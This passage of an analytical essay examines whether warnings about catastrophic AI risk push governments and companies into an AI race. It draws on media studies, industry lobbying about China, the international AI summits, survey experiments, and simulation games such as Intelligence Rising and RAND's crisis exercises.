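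The killer-robots story is the closest of the four to a warning about catastrophe. It was mainly about autonomous weapons, but the search terms included "existential risk" and "threat to humanity". This story and the competition story both peaked in 2015 as a share of articles about AI. By 2020, the killer-robots story had fallen to 0.2%, while the competition story, which had dipped and then levelled off, was at 1.3%. So race talk could continue without a steady supply of frightening stories, although those of 2015 could have helped start it.

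These counts are rough. The software looked for words such as "battle" or "rivalry" within 20 characters of a mention of AI, so it counted a contest between two software companies the same as one between two armies. About 30% of the competition stories came from three press release services. The study also ends two years before ChatGPT was released.

Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, examined a more recent sample of 300,000 words about AI from politicians, civil servants, companies, campaigners, academics and the public in the EU, Britain and the United States. He found that four metaphors dominated: a war, a building, a journey, and a journey that is also a race. He thinks industry speakers choose their metaphors deliberately and campaigners for safer AI do not.

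### China as an argument against regulation

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) is a thematic analysis of the "Oversight of AI" hearings, which a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. One recurring idea was "AI nationalism", which includes the belief that letting American companies develop AI freely protects American values. Industry witnesses presented this idea, and several senators then adopted it.

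We would expect that order if the witnesses persuaded the senators, but the senators had been hearing about Chinese technology for years and may already have agreed with the witnesses.

Companies have long used the argument. Transformer's history of it draws on a forthcoming paper that the article's author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate about a privacy scandal at Facebook, warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In January 2025, the day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration, the chief executive of the data company Scale AI took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI War". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan,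 and gave beating China as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and loosen copyright limits on training data.

Sam Altman's 2017 pitch to American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" is an early example. Nobody has produced public evidence that such a project existed. The pitch seems to have failed, since OpenAI's first very large investment came from Microsoft in 2019.

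Companies have had mixed results with the argument in legislatures too. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, warned on a website that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the site. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it regulated models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them. In 2025 Congress considered stopping states from regulating AI for ten years. According to Lawfare, advertisements for this moratorium argued that "we can't let China get the upper hand". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

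People who agree there is a race can also draw opposite conclusions from it. At an event in September 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, accepted that the most advanced chips needed controls but wanted to spread American technology around the world, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). AMD sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so each position suited the speaker's business.

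Most of these speakers warned about China and said little about the dangers of AI itself. The investor Marc Andreessen combined the two subjects when he wrote that the greatest risk of AI was that China would use it to win global dominance. Such lobbying is good evidence of race dynamics, but it can't show that warnings about unsafe AI made anyone keener to build it.

### Winning first and tidying up later

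*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) examines how people use the AI race as an argument against regulation. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should put off regulating AI until it has secured its lead. His sources include speeches, congressional hearings, executive orders and the comments American companies sent the government in March 2025 on its planned AI strategy.

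OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and that state laws on AI could undermine national security. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. Anthropic asked for fewer barriers to deploying AI quickly, but it also wanted federal agencies to be able to quickly assess any powerful system.

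Amodei's testimony to the Senate in July 2023 comes closest, of Abiri's examples, to a warning that encourages racing. Amodei predicted that AI would pose grave threats to national security within two to three years, and argued that pausing American development would only hand power to adversaries. Abiri thinks this framing encourages acceleration. But Amodei also asked for a regime of testing and auditing new models, so following all his recommendations would have meant more regulation of AI.

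Abiri argues that giving up regulation makes sense only if a lead in AI lasts, if rules slow developers down a lot, and if the security gained by being first outweighs the new dangers of deploying AI quickly. He finds the first assumption especially weak. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of different models, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. User preferences are a narrow measure of capability, but if competitors can copy advances within months, the race is less decisive, as Emery-Xu and colleagues' model defines the term, and developers gain less by taking risks to win it.

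Abiri also finds that competition affects international agreements, because each power is wary of limits that might bind it more than its rival. This is a reasonable interpretation of the documents, but he chose his examples to illustrate an argument and did not sample them systematically, so they can't show how often the race argument decided an outcome.

### How much of the race is fiction

Ó hÉigeartaigh has become more critical of race language since 2018. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He calls the idea of a race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because it could be self-fulfilling.

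Chinese leaders do use competitive language, though. Abiri quotes Xi Jinping telling officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. In July 2023 China dropped a proposed licensing requirement from its rules on generative AI but kept strict controls on political content. Some scholars think it dropped the requirement to give its companies an advantage. Abiri acknowledges that the evidence about Beijing is more circumstantial because the government does not deliberate in public.

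These findings are compatible if the fiction is specifically that China is trying to reach superintelligence first and dominate everyone else. China wants to be a leading AI power, but that does not mean it has this goal. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, none of which gave any country permanent control of the world. According to Transformer, the five-year plan that China released in March 2026 mentions exploring ways to develop general AI, but only cautiously.

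In *Arms Race or Innovation Race?* (2025), Stefka Schmid and three co-authors at German universities reach a similar middle position. They find that governments mix economic, security and status motives when they talk about AI, and seldom use their opportunities to cooperate. American behaviour doesn't fully match arms-race language either. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls.

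### The charge that warnings are advertising

Some critics say that warnings of human extinction serve the companies that issue them. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* criticized "doomsday talk" in an editorial excerpted by the AI Now Institute, a critic of the technology industry. They wrote that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to develop it so that they can benefit from it and control it. They argued that this attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry, and objected that it lets executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

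Their first point is almost exactly the worry that Guest and colleagues raised four months later. People who found the warnings exaggerated and people who wanted to spread them described the same side effect. But the editors offered no example of a country that started or expanded an AI programme because of talk about extinction.

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with tobacco companies, which responded to evidence that smoking was harmful by asking for more research. Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, argues that AI executives talk about enormous future dangers to make present ones, such as discrimination and deepfakes, look small, and to make it seem that only the makers of AI can control it.

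As evidence, Kayser-Bril points out that some executives called for a pause in March 2023 and then did not pause. In September 2023, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the wording of an open letter about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. Moments later she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States, and he says she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act some months later. He thinks the executives probably did not secretly agree on a strategy, but saw that the story worked and kept telling it.

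Von der Leyen's speech is good evidence that the letter's language reached a powerful politician. The rest of Kayser-Bril's argument is harder to establish. The final AI Act included special duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which would be a surprising result if the letter was part of a campaign against regulation. Kayser-Bril also writes that earlier government documents, such as the American ones from 2016, never listed societal collapse among the risks of AI. That may be true, although the White House did discuss superintelligence that year.

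Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares reply to this sort of charge in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an executive's motives don't show how a very intelligent machine would behave. A danger may be real even if talking about it is profitable, and anyone who wants to know whether it is real has to examine the technology.

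They also point out that researchers with no company to promote gave the same warnings years earlier. The two say they told Altman and Musk, before OpenAI existed, that founding it seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger, and that they later advised Amodei against his push to build ever larger models. If their account is right, OpenAI's founders started the company after hearing an explicit argument against doing so, as well as general warnings about AI.

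Yudkowsky and Soares add that AI companies often play the danger down. When Altman testified to Congress in May 2023, he listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and cyberattacks but left out the threat to humanity's existence that he had written about in 2015. Two weeks later he signed the open letter about extinction that von der Leyen would repeat. If he relied on talk of extinction to sell AI, he would probably have mentioned it to the Senate, though he might have thought it would impress investors but alarm legislators.

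The reply is a good answer to people who dismiss the danger because executives profit from talking about it. It is not an answer to the editors of *Nature* on competition between nations, since even a sincere and accurate warning could make a government want to build AI first. *AI Risks* (Schneier on Security, 2023) describes a public debate between factions, some worried about the distant future and others about present harms, revenue or national security. A listener may hear all of them in the same week, so it is hard to attribute the listener's response to any one faction.

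### From words to effects

Public language can be a poor guide to what officials think. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Axios reporters who wrote in January 2025 that members of President Biden's team had real concerns about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but that every background conversation with senior officials came back to China. Someone who studied only those officials' speeches might therefore have overestimated how much caution guided them.

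The language of a race can also mislead, because an official may use it to sell a policy they want for other reasons. Samm Sacks, a China specialist, told Transformer about an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

Ducci and Lee make a rare attempt to show that stories shape policy, in a study of the wider American "tech war" with China. They argue that changes in the dominant American story about China shaped the US turn against economic engagement, while many scholars of international relations think the United States changed course because China had become more powerful. China's power and the stories about it changed during the same years, so their effects are hard to separate. Researchers who study AI have the same problem, since people talk more about both danger and competition whenever a much better model comes out.

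### Four summits

Governments have also held a series of large international summits on AI. The first had "safety" in its title, but by the third the main subject was economic opportunity. The summits are a natural place to look for evidence of whether warnings about AI make officials want to build it.

| Summit | Main themes | Who signed the main declaration | Money announced | What it left behind |
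|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Risks from the most advanced models | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | £300 million for British AI supercomputers | British and American safety institutes, and an international scientific report |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | 10 countries and the EU, without China | £8.5 million in British grants for safety research | Safety commitments from 16 companies, and plans for a network of institutes |
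| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Economic opportunity and AI in the public interest | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | €109 billion for France, and a €200 billion EU plan | A foundation for public-interest AI |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Development and wider access to AI | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | About $210 billion from two Indian companies | Voluntary schemes for sharing AI tools and skills |

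At the Bletchley summit, governments recognised that advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Abiri points out that the only binding commitment in their declaration was to meet again. At this meeting about AI's dangers, China's representative, Wu Zhaohui, defended access to the technology, saying that all countries had equal rights to develop and use it. But China had made the same demand two weeks earlier in its own proposals on AI governance.

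The safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities and study how to make them safer, are the most lasting result of the early summits. Months before Bletchley, Britain had announced £100 million for the taskforce that became its institute, so the summit was only partly responsible for it. The United States launched its own institute that November. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) reports that Japan, Canada and South Korea announced plans for others, and that the United States set up an international network a year later.

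At the Paris summit, US Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Shortly afterwards, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and took on the task of guarding American technology against burdensome foreign rules. Kraus reports that several of the institutes were still testing models together that summer.

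Whether a country signed a summit's statement is a poor measure of its caution about AI. Britain declined to sign in Paris, partly because, it said, the statement did too little about national security. The United States signed in New Delhi, even though the head of its delegation rejected global governance of AI there.

### Why the summits changed

The summits themselves might have spread enthusiasm. They brought heads of government together with AI executives and gave the technology much publicity, which is how an attention hazard would work. The British government announced its £300 million for supercomputers on the first day at Bletchley, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said researchers needed such tools to understand how advanced AI works. But the government had already promised a large investment in computing that March, and the same machines can serve safety research and the development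 of more powerful AI.

France's change of position is a better test, because France chose the theme of the Paris summit. In 2022 it proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models. In November 2023, about two weeks after the Bletchley summit, it joined Germany and Italy in arguing that developers of these models should regulate themselves, so that Europeans could compete in "the global race of AI".

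Kraus attributes France's resistance to the AI Act's rules to a commercial interest that predated the Bletchley summit. This explanation is more convincing than blaming the summit, even though the timing suggests a link. The French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million in June 2023. One of its co-founders, Cédric O, was a former French minister and a founding member of President Emmanuel Macron's party, and he warned that the AI Act could kill the company. Macron had wanted to support French technology since 2017.

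Donald Trump's victory in November 2024 explains another part of the change. It accounts for Vance's speech and probably for much of what followed, because Trump's officials saw regulation as a threat to American companies and suspected that "AI safety" was a cover for left-wing policies. Other governments may also have avoided talking about AI safety to stay on good terms with Washington. But the victory can't account for the French summit's original theme, because France began planning the summit before Trump won.

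Other international meetings changed in a similar way. In 2023 the G7 produced a code of conduct for AI developers that covered risks such as self-replicating models, and two years later its leaders issued a statement on AI that did not contain the word "safety". At the 2024 Munich Security Conference companies pledged to limit AI's threat to elections, and nobody replaced the pledge in 2025 after it expired. NATO promised in 2025 to adopt new technologies within two years of identifying a need, and accepted some extra risk to do so. Many of the same governments attended all these meetings, so the meetings are not independent cases. But their hosts and agendas differed, which suggests that the main causes of the change lay outside the meetings themselves.

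The enthusiasm in Paris also looks different from the kind Guest and colleagues described, which starts when a listener believes a warning. Vance dismissed the warnings, and the investors had more than two years of successful products to convince them that AI was worth money.

Kraus traces both the alarm and the enthusiasm to the release of ChatGPT. Within months, thousands of people had signed the letter calling for a pause, Google's managers had declared a "code red" and Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI. Anyone counting speeches from 2023 would find warnings and investment rising together, even if neither caused the other.

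## Survey experiments and simulation games

A survey experiment avoids the problem that warnings and investment in AI rose together, because researchers use a computer to choose at random which participants read a warning. They then ask everyone the same questions. The participants who don't read the warning are the control group.

Chance alone decides who is in each group, so the groups should be alike on average in age, politics and everything else, including how keen they already were on AI. The researchers therefore don't need to know what anyone thought beforehand. If people who read the warning then answer differently, either the warning changed their answers or the groups happened to differ from the start. Statistical tests show how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

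### Three messages about an arms race

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran the most relevant experiment as part of a survey of 2,000 Americans, which the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published in January 2019. All participants read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons and other uses. A control group of about a quarter read nothing else. The others each read one of three additional messages, which GovAI's *Appendix B* gives in full.

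The nationalist message reported that some military and technology leaders wanted the government to invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo in which a senior national security official compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project.

The other two messages opened with the same paragraph. It warned that the two countries might rush to deploy military AI they could not fully understand or control, which could lead to catastrophic accidents, such as rapid escalation involving nuclear weapons. One message then quoted Elon Musk, who thought competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. The other quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who warned that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation but added that researchers could "create AI for the good of the world".

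Participants then rated their agreement with two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if it had to give up some advantages. The table shows average scores on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement), excluding people who answered "don't know".

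| Message | People | Agreed with more military AI | Disagreed | Average score | Agreed with cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 510 | 49% | 14% | 0.62 | 49% |
| Nationalist | 505 | 48% | 17% | 0.54 | 46% |
| Danger of war, quoting Musk | 493 | 46% | 20% | 0.43 | 50% |
| Danger of war, quoting Hawking | 492 | 50% | 13% | 0.61 | 51% |

Only the message quoting Musk clearly changed people's opinions, and it made them less keen on military AI. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports a 27% fall in agreement but doesn't explain what the percentage measures. It can't be percentage points, because the share of people who agreed fell by only three points. The average score fell from 0.62 to 0.43, or about 31%, so the 27% is probably a similar comparison after some statistical adjustment. The data and code are public, according to Zhang and Dafoe's *Appendix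 A* (2019), so readers can check this.

This result is uncertain for two reasons. First, Zhang and Dafoe made six comparisons, testing three messages against the control group on two questions. Even if none of the messages had any effect, the chance that at least one comparison would pass the usual statistical test is roughly one in four. Second, the Hawking message contained the same paragraph about catastrophe but barely changed the average score. Treating the two messages as a single warning about war makes the effect about half as large. Musk's mention of a world war may have frightened people more, or Hawking's hopeful ending may have reassured them, but luck could also explain part of the difference.

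The nationalist message openly encouraged a race, but people who read it were, if anything, slightly less keen on military AI than the control group. Perhaps they had already heard its arguments. Both groups had also just read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment can't show what effect that news had on its own.

So the experiment provides no evidence that warnings backfire, and a little evidence that they can work. But Zhang and Dafoe tested a warning about racing, not a warning that AI itself will be powerful and hard to control. Someone who believes that the race would cause the catastrophe has a reason to stay out of it. The experiment also asked about military AI, so it would not have detected participants who came away wanting more AI in hospitals or offices.

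Many participants did not see investment and cooperation as alternatives. Zhang and Dafoe found almost no correlation between people's answers to the two questions across the whole sample (−0.05, where −1 would mean that the answers were exact opposites). In GovAI's *Appendix C*, the correlation is −0.12 among people who had read Musk's warning, which suggests that a few more of them saw a conflict. Many voters would therefore see no inconsistency in a politician calling for talks with China and a bigger military AI budget in the same speech.

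Zhang and Dafoe's survey also gives some evidence that ordinary Americans don't want AI more when it sounds more powerful. When asked about AI in general, 41% of participants supported developing it and 22% opposed it. Support fell to 31% and opposition rose to 27% when they were asked about machines that could do almost every economically relevant task better than a typical person. But the same people answered both questions, without random assignment, and before reaching the second they had answered many others about what AI might do wrong.

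### Headlines about human extinction

More recent experiments have tested warnings about AI itself. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three 2024 experiments with 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans recruited in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already doing, as Nicolas Kayser-Bril and other critics of the industry have argued. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present problems such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences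 in the writing would not affect the results.

The extinction headlines made people more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the average rose by 0.28 in the February experiment and 0.25 in the June one. Hoes and Gilardi also used a ten-point scale in June, on which the average rose by 0.31, but this increase was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

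The May and June experiments showed no consistent sign that reading about extinction distracted people from AI's present harms. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that fell just short of significance after the same correction. In the larger June experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily have been chance. In every group in June, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

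This is fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines make people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about anything else. Hoes and Gilardi list 19 things they measured, including support for AI governance and willingness to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but not support for building AI, so we can't tell whether the headlines also made people want to build it.

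Their experiments also show how hard it is to separate belief in AI's power from belief in its danger. To measure beliefs about what AI could do, they asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Someone might choose a higher number because they now think AI will be very powerful, that it will go wrong, or both. The argument that warnings backfire depends on people accepting that AI will be powerful faster than they accept that it will go wrong. Hoes and Gilardi noticed that the question mixed several ideas and later asked separately about likelihood and impact, but those questions were still about harm. In May they also asked how powerful people thought AI was. A future experiment could ask participants both that question and whether their own country should build more AI.

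### Crisis stories and missing experiments

A story about an imminent crisis might have a different effect from a headline. In a small online pilot with 42 volunteers, about half imagined being the US president and learning that a Chinese AI system had begun to improve itself rapidly. In the scenario, advisers recommended an immediate military strike, and 38% of the volunteers in this group authorised it. The group as a whole then thought the United States and China were slightly more likely to cooperate at some point in the next century than the control group did. For example, they put the chance of a mutual pause in AI development at 19% on average, compared with 13% for the control group.

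The pilot is weak evidence because each group had only about 20 people, and they came from an online community that often discusses AI risk. Participants also predicted what governments would do rather than saying what they themselves wanted. The pilot is mainly useful as a design that someone could repeat with a larger and more varied sample.

There seems to be no published experiment in which a random selection of officials, executives or AI researchers received a warning and then said how much they wanted their own side to build AI. That experiment would come closest to testing the claim of Guest and colleagues, which is about people with influence over AI. It would be hard to run, because such people are few and busy, and may be reluctant to answer a stranger honestly about national strategy.

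### What Americans want from an AI race

Opinion polls can't fill this gap, because pollsters ask everyone the same questions and don't vary what people hear beforehand. But the polls show how much support there is for racing.

In spring 2025, the research organisation RAND asked 2,000 Americans to rate the importance of US leadership in AI from 0 to 10. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 37% chose 10 and 72% chose at least 6. In June 2026, 43% of the 3,488 adults surveyed for Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) called US leadership extremely or very important, and 22% called it not too important or not at all important. The two questions used different scales, so the results don't show whether Americans became more or less keen on leading.

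RAND found that people who knew more about AI applications such as ChatGPT placed more importance on US leadership, even after allowing for sex, age and education. They were no more worried than others about China taking the lead. RAND suggests that many Americans want to lead because they see opportunities in the technology. If so, people can be enthusiastic about leading in AI without fearing a rival. But the survey can't show that learning about AI makes people want their country to lead, since people who already like a technology are more likely to try it.

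Pew's results also cast some doubt on a simple link between fear of falling behind and wanting to race. More Americans thought China was ahead in AI (36%) than thought the United States was (12%). Women were more likely than men to think China was ahead, but less likely to think it very important for the United States to lead. These are group averages, and some people may well want to race because they think their country is losing.

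When pollsters make people choose between AI safety and AI leadership, people tend to choose safety. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling company Change Research. Most preferred stricter rules on AI even if this meant giving up the American lead. Republicans were less keen on regulation than Democrats, but more of them wanted it than opposed it. In a Change Research survey a year earlier, most voters wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress, so indifference to China doesn't explain these answers.

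*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a survey with a similar result. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations, paid for the survey. The coalition had an interest in the result because many of its members see AI as a threat to their work.

Concern about AI can also coexist with support for using it in war. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, measured both. In a set of questions worded for the United States, agreement that AI poses risks, including to humanity's existence, averaged 5.30 on a scale from 1 to 7. Respondents also rated the appropriateness of several military uses of AI, such as choosing targets for air strikes, at 4.88 on average. Someone who scores high on both might want military AI because the technology frightens them or despite that fear, and the averages fit either explanation.

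### How Intelligence Rising works

Survey respondents take a few seconds to say what they want, while players in a simulation game have several hours to act on what they want, against opponents with different goals.

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to build what its designers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. The designers began work on it in 2018 at research centres in Oxford and Cambridge. They wanted players to explore how AI might develop and become more aware of its catastrophic risks, so the game serves as a warning about AI.

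*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules of an AI race simulation game and what three facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. There are usually four teams, two playing the American and Chinese governments and two playing technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn represents two years, in which a team decides how to spend its research capacity and can take up to two policy actions, such as proposing a treaty, bribing a rival's researchers or blockading Taiwan.

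The teams commit to their choices before they see what the other teams have done, and can keep some choices secret. The facilitator then works out the results, using dice and each team's scores for budget and for soft, hard and cyber power. Research follows a chart that shows which advances depend on earlier ones. As AI improves, it creates problems such as unemployment, which the players can deal with or ignore. If a team deploys radically transformative AI, another dice roll helps determine whether it is safe.

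The players knew much more about AI than most people do. In at least 10 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. Five games took place at effective altruism conferences, and four were for groups from AI companies.

### What the players did

When the teams' research was public, the technology companies almost always raced each other. They spent much of their time persuading governments that AI safety mattered, but often neglected it themselves until the last moment. Players stole research from each other in most games. In quite a few, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

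In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly asked the team that was about to deploy radically transformative AI whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns. No team chose to wait. Many of the players knew about the dangers of AI before the game started, so their choices are some evidence that people can understand a warning, repeat it to others and race anyway.

The players also had reasons to deploy that a real company might not have. They had been given a goal, nobody would be hurt if the dice went against them, and the game was nearly over, so a team that waited on the last turn would have gone home without finding out what happened. Their choice is still uncomfortable, but it is weaker evidence of what a chief executive would do than the result alone suggests.

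In almost every game, though, at least one team championed safety, sometimes starting halfway through, as its players apparently recognised the risks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that some of these teams may have been following their players' own opinions, or cynically trying to gain soft power. Some players also agreed to pause AI development before it reached the most advanced level, well before anyone had a finished system to deploy, and these games often ended better.

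Governments usually opened serious negotiations late, when one side was close to winning, and mostly failed to find terms both could accept in the little time left. When they did reach a deal, facilitators could secretly ask each team whether it would keep its promise, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity chose to cheat. The best results came when players recognised the problem early, built trust over several turns and agreed on ways to check compliance. Even strong early safety measures could fade, because governments sometimes moved on to other goals.

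Some of this behaviour came from the rules. The designers built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and they made AI progress faster than they expected it to be in reality, partly to surprise the players. Every team could win by being more powerful than the others. These rules made a race unsurprising, so it is more informative that cooperation was so fragile, even among people who had come to learn about AI risk.

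### How the game changed people's views

After almost 200 hours of these games, the facilitators had become much more worried about an AI race, particularly about a war between the United States and China. They had also come to accept China winning, as long as an agreement protected the independence of Western countries, because that would be far better than a global catastrophe. They thought such an agreement might have to guarantee the survival of both democratic and non-democratic governments, because a country that expects to lose everything has a reason to attack first.

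Gruetzemacher and colleagues also concluded that changing how people develop AI requires changing the incentives of governments and companies, not just explaining the dangers or lobbying. This is a reason to doubt both that a good briefing will make an official more careful and that one bad briefing will start a race.

In this case, long exposure to stories about a race made people more cautious. But these three people had helped create the game because they were already worried about AI, and they wrote the account of what they learned themselves. They also discussed their games with each other, so their opinions are not independent.

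The facilitators also thought that players often changed their minds. In their view, playing made it seem normal to believe that AI could transform the world, and many players left with a better understanding of how much computing power and cybersecurity would matter. This could prepare people to make policy, but it could also increase enthusiasm for building AI, since a player who leaves believing that AI will be decisive and that chips are the key to it might push for more chips. The facilitators' impressions don't show whether anyone did. When they wrote, a separate team was using surveys and interviews to measure the game's effects on players more carefully.

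To find out whether the game causes enthusiasm or caution, researchers would need to compare its players with similar people who had not played. Many players had asked to take part, or belonged to a group that had, and they kept reading the news afterwards. ChatGPT came out about halfway through the period and may have changed their views more than any game. Researchers could also test whether a briefing on AI risk makes teams race more or less by running some games with it and some without. The facilitators kept written records of only 17 of the 43 games and relied on memory for much of the rest.

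### Crisis exercises with officials

Most players of Intelligence Rising were not in government, and some people think it might be better to keep it that way. In a discussion of the forum post *It is time to start war gaming for AGI*, one participant wondered whether national governments should run such exercises, but didn't want to take the idea to the military "only to have them become excited by capabilities". This is the same concern that people have about safety dialogues, and the participant gave no example of a game having this effect.

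Governments are taking part in AI simulation exercises. RAND runs a series called Day After AGI, in which participants play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis. They discuss what an AI emergency means for national security, review options supposedly prepared by their staff and recommend a response to the president. When Rich Girven of the RAND team described the project, it had run 52 sessions of about two hours each, using nine scenarios.

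The scenarios differ in how much they encourage participants to think about a race. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on one series of exercises, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a second scenario. In a third, someone accidentally releases a virus that AI helped design, causing a pandemic. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs of this scenario with 119 participants, including senior government officials.

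RAND has also worked with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila on exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how between 15 and 20 senior officials in each country played cabinet ministers in a scenario where criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional AI model backed by the officials' own government, for cyberattacks. The officials had to deal with the damage, whereas players of Intelligence Rising spend most of the game trying to build the most advanced AI before anyone else.

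An official who spends an afternoon playing a minister cleaning up after FlowGPT practises thinking about safeguards, while one who tries to beat China to transformative AI practises racing. The second exercise would probably produce more enthusiasm for building AI, but this is a guess. RAND designed its exercises to help governments prepare for a crisis, and what an official recommends during one doesn't show how the exercise affected their views.

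### The people who can build AI

Hardly any of the people in the survey experiments could build advanced AI or order anyone else to. They can vote, sign petitions and refuse to use a product, and their opinions matter for regulation. But Leake worried about the few eager listeners with money, chips or political power, and the public's average response may be a poor guide to theirs.

Zhang and Dafoe's experiment was too small to detect whether a warning made one reader in a hundred, or about five people in a group of 500, want to build AI. If the warning also made everyone else slightly more careful, the average would show that it had worked. With groups of about 500, the share of people who strongly support military AI has to change by roughly five percentage points to stand out from chance. That share was 18% among people who read Musk's warning and 23% in the control group, so strong support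 seems to have fallen. This is mildly reassuring about the public, but it leaves open how the few people who run AI companies would have reacted.

The people most likely to build AI may also be more supportive of it to begin with. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, participants with experience of computer science or programming were noticeably more supportive of developing AI than others of the same age, sex, education and income. Men, graduates and people with high incomes were also more supportive. This is a reason not to assume that the people most likely to build AI respond to a warning in the same way as others, though it doesn't show that they respond differently.

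The four Intelligence Rising games at AI companies involved people much closer to the decisions, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't report findings from those games separately. RAND's exercises may be a better opportunity, because officials already attend them. RAND could choose at random which groups play a version with a foreign rival close behind, then ask everyone how fast their country should build AI. It would need many sessions because people in the same room influence each other. The 119 participants in the pandemic exercises, for example, would count as closer to ten independent cases.

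## The record of track-two dialogues

Track-two dialogues reach people whom survey experiments usually miss, such as former officials, senior scientists and company researchers whose advice a minister might take. If warnings make influential people want to build AI, these meetings are one place where that could happen. Scientists and former officials have held unofficial talks about dangerous technologies since the 1950s, so the record is long. But most of its writers asked whether the talks had done any good, and seldom whether participants left more enthusiastic about the technology.

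### Pugwash

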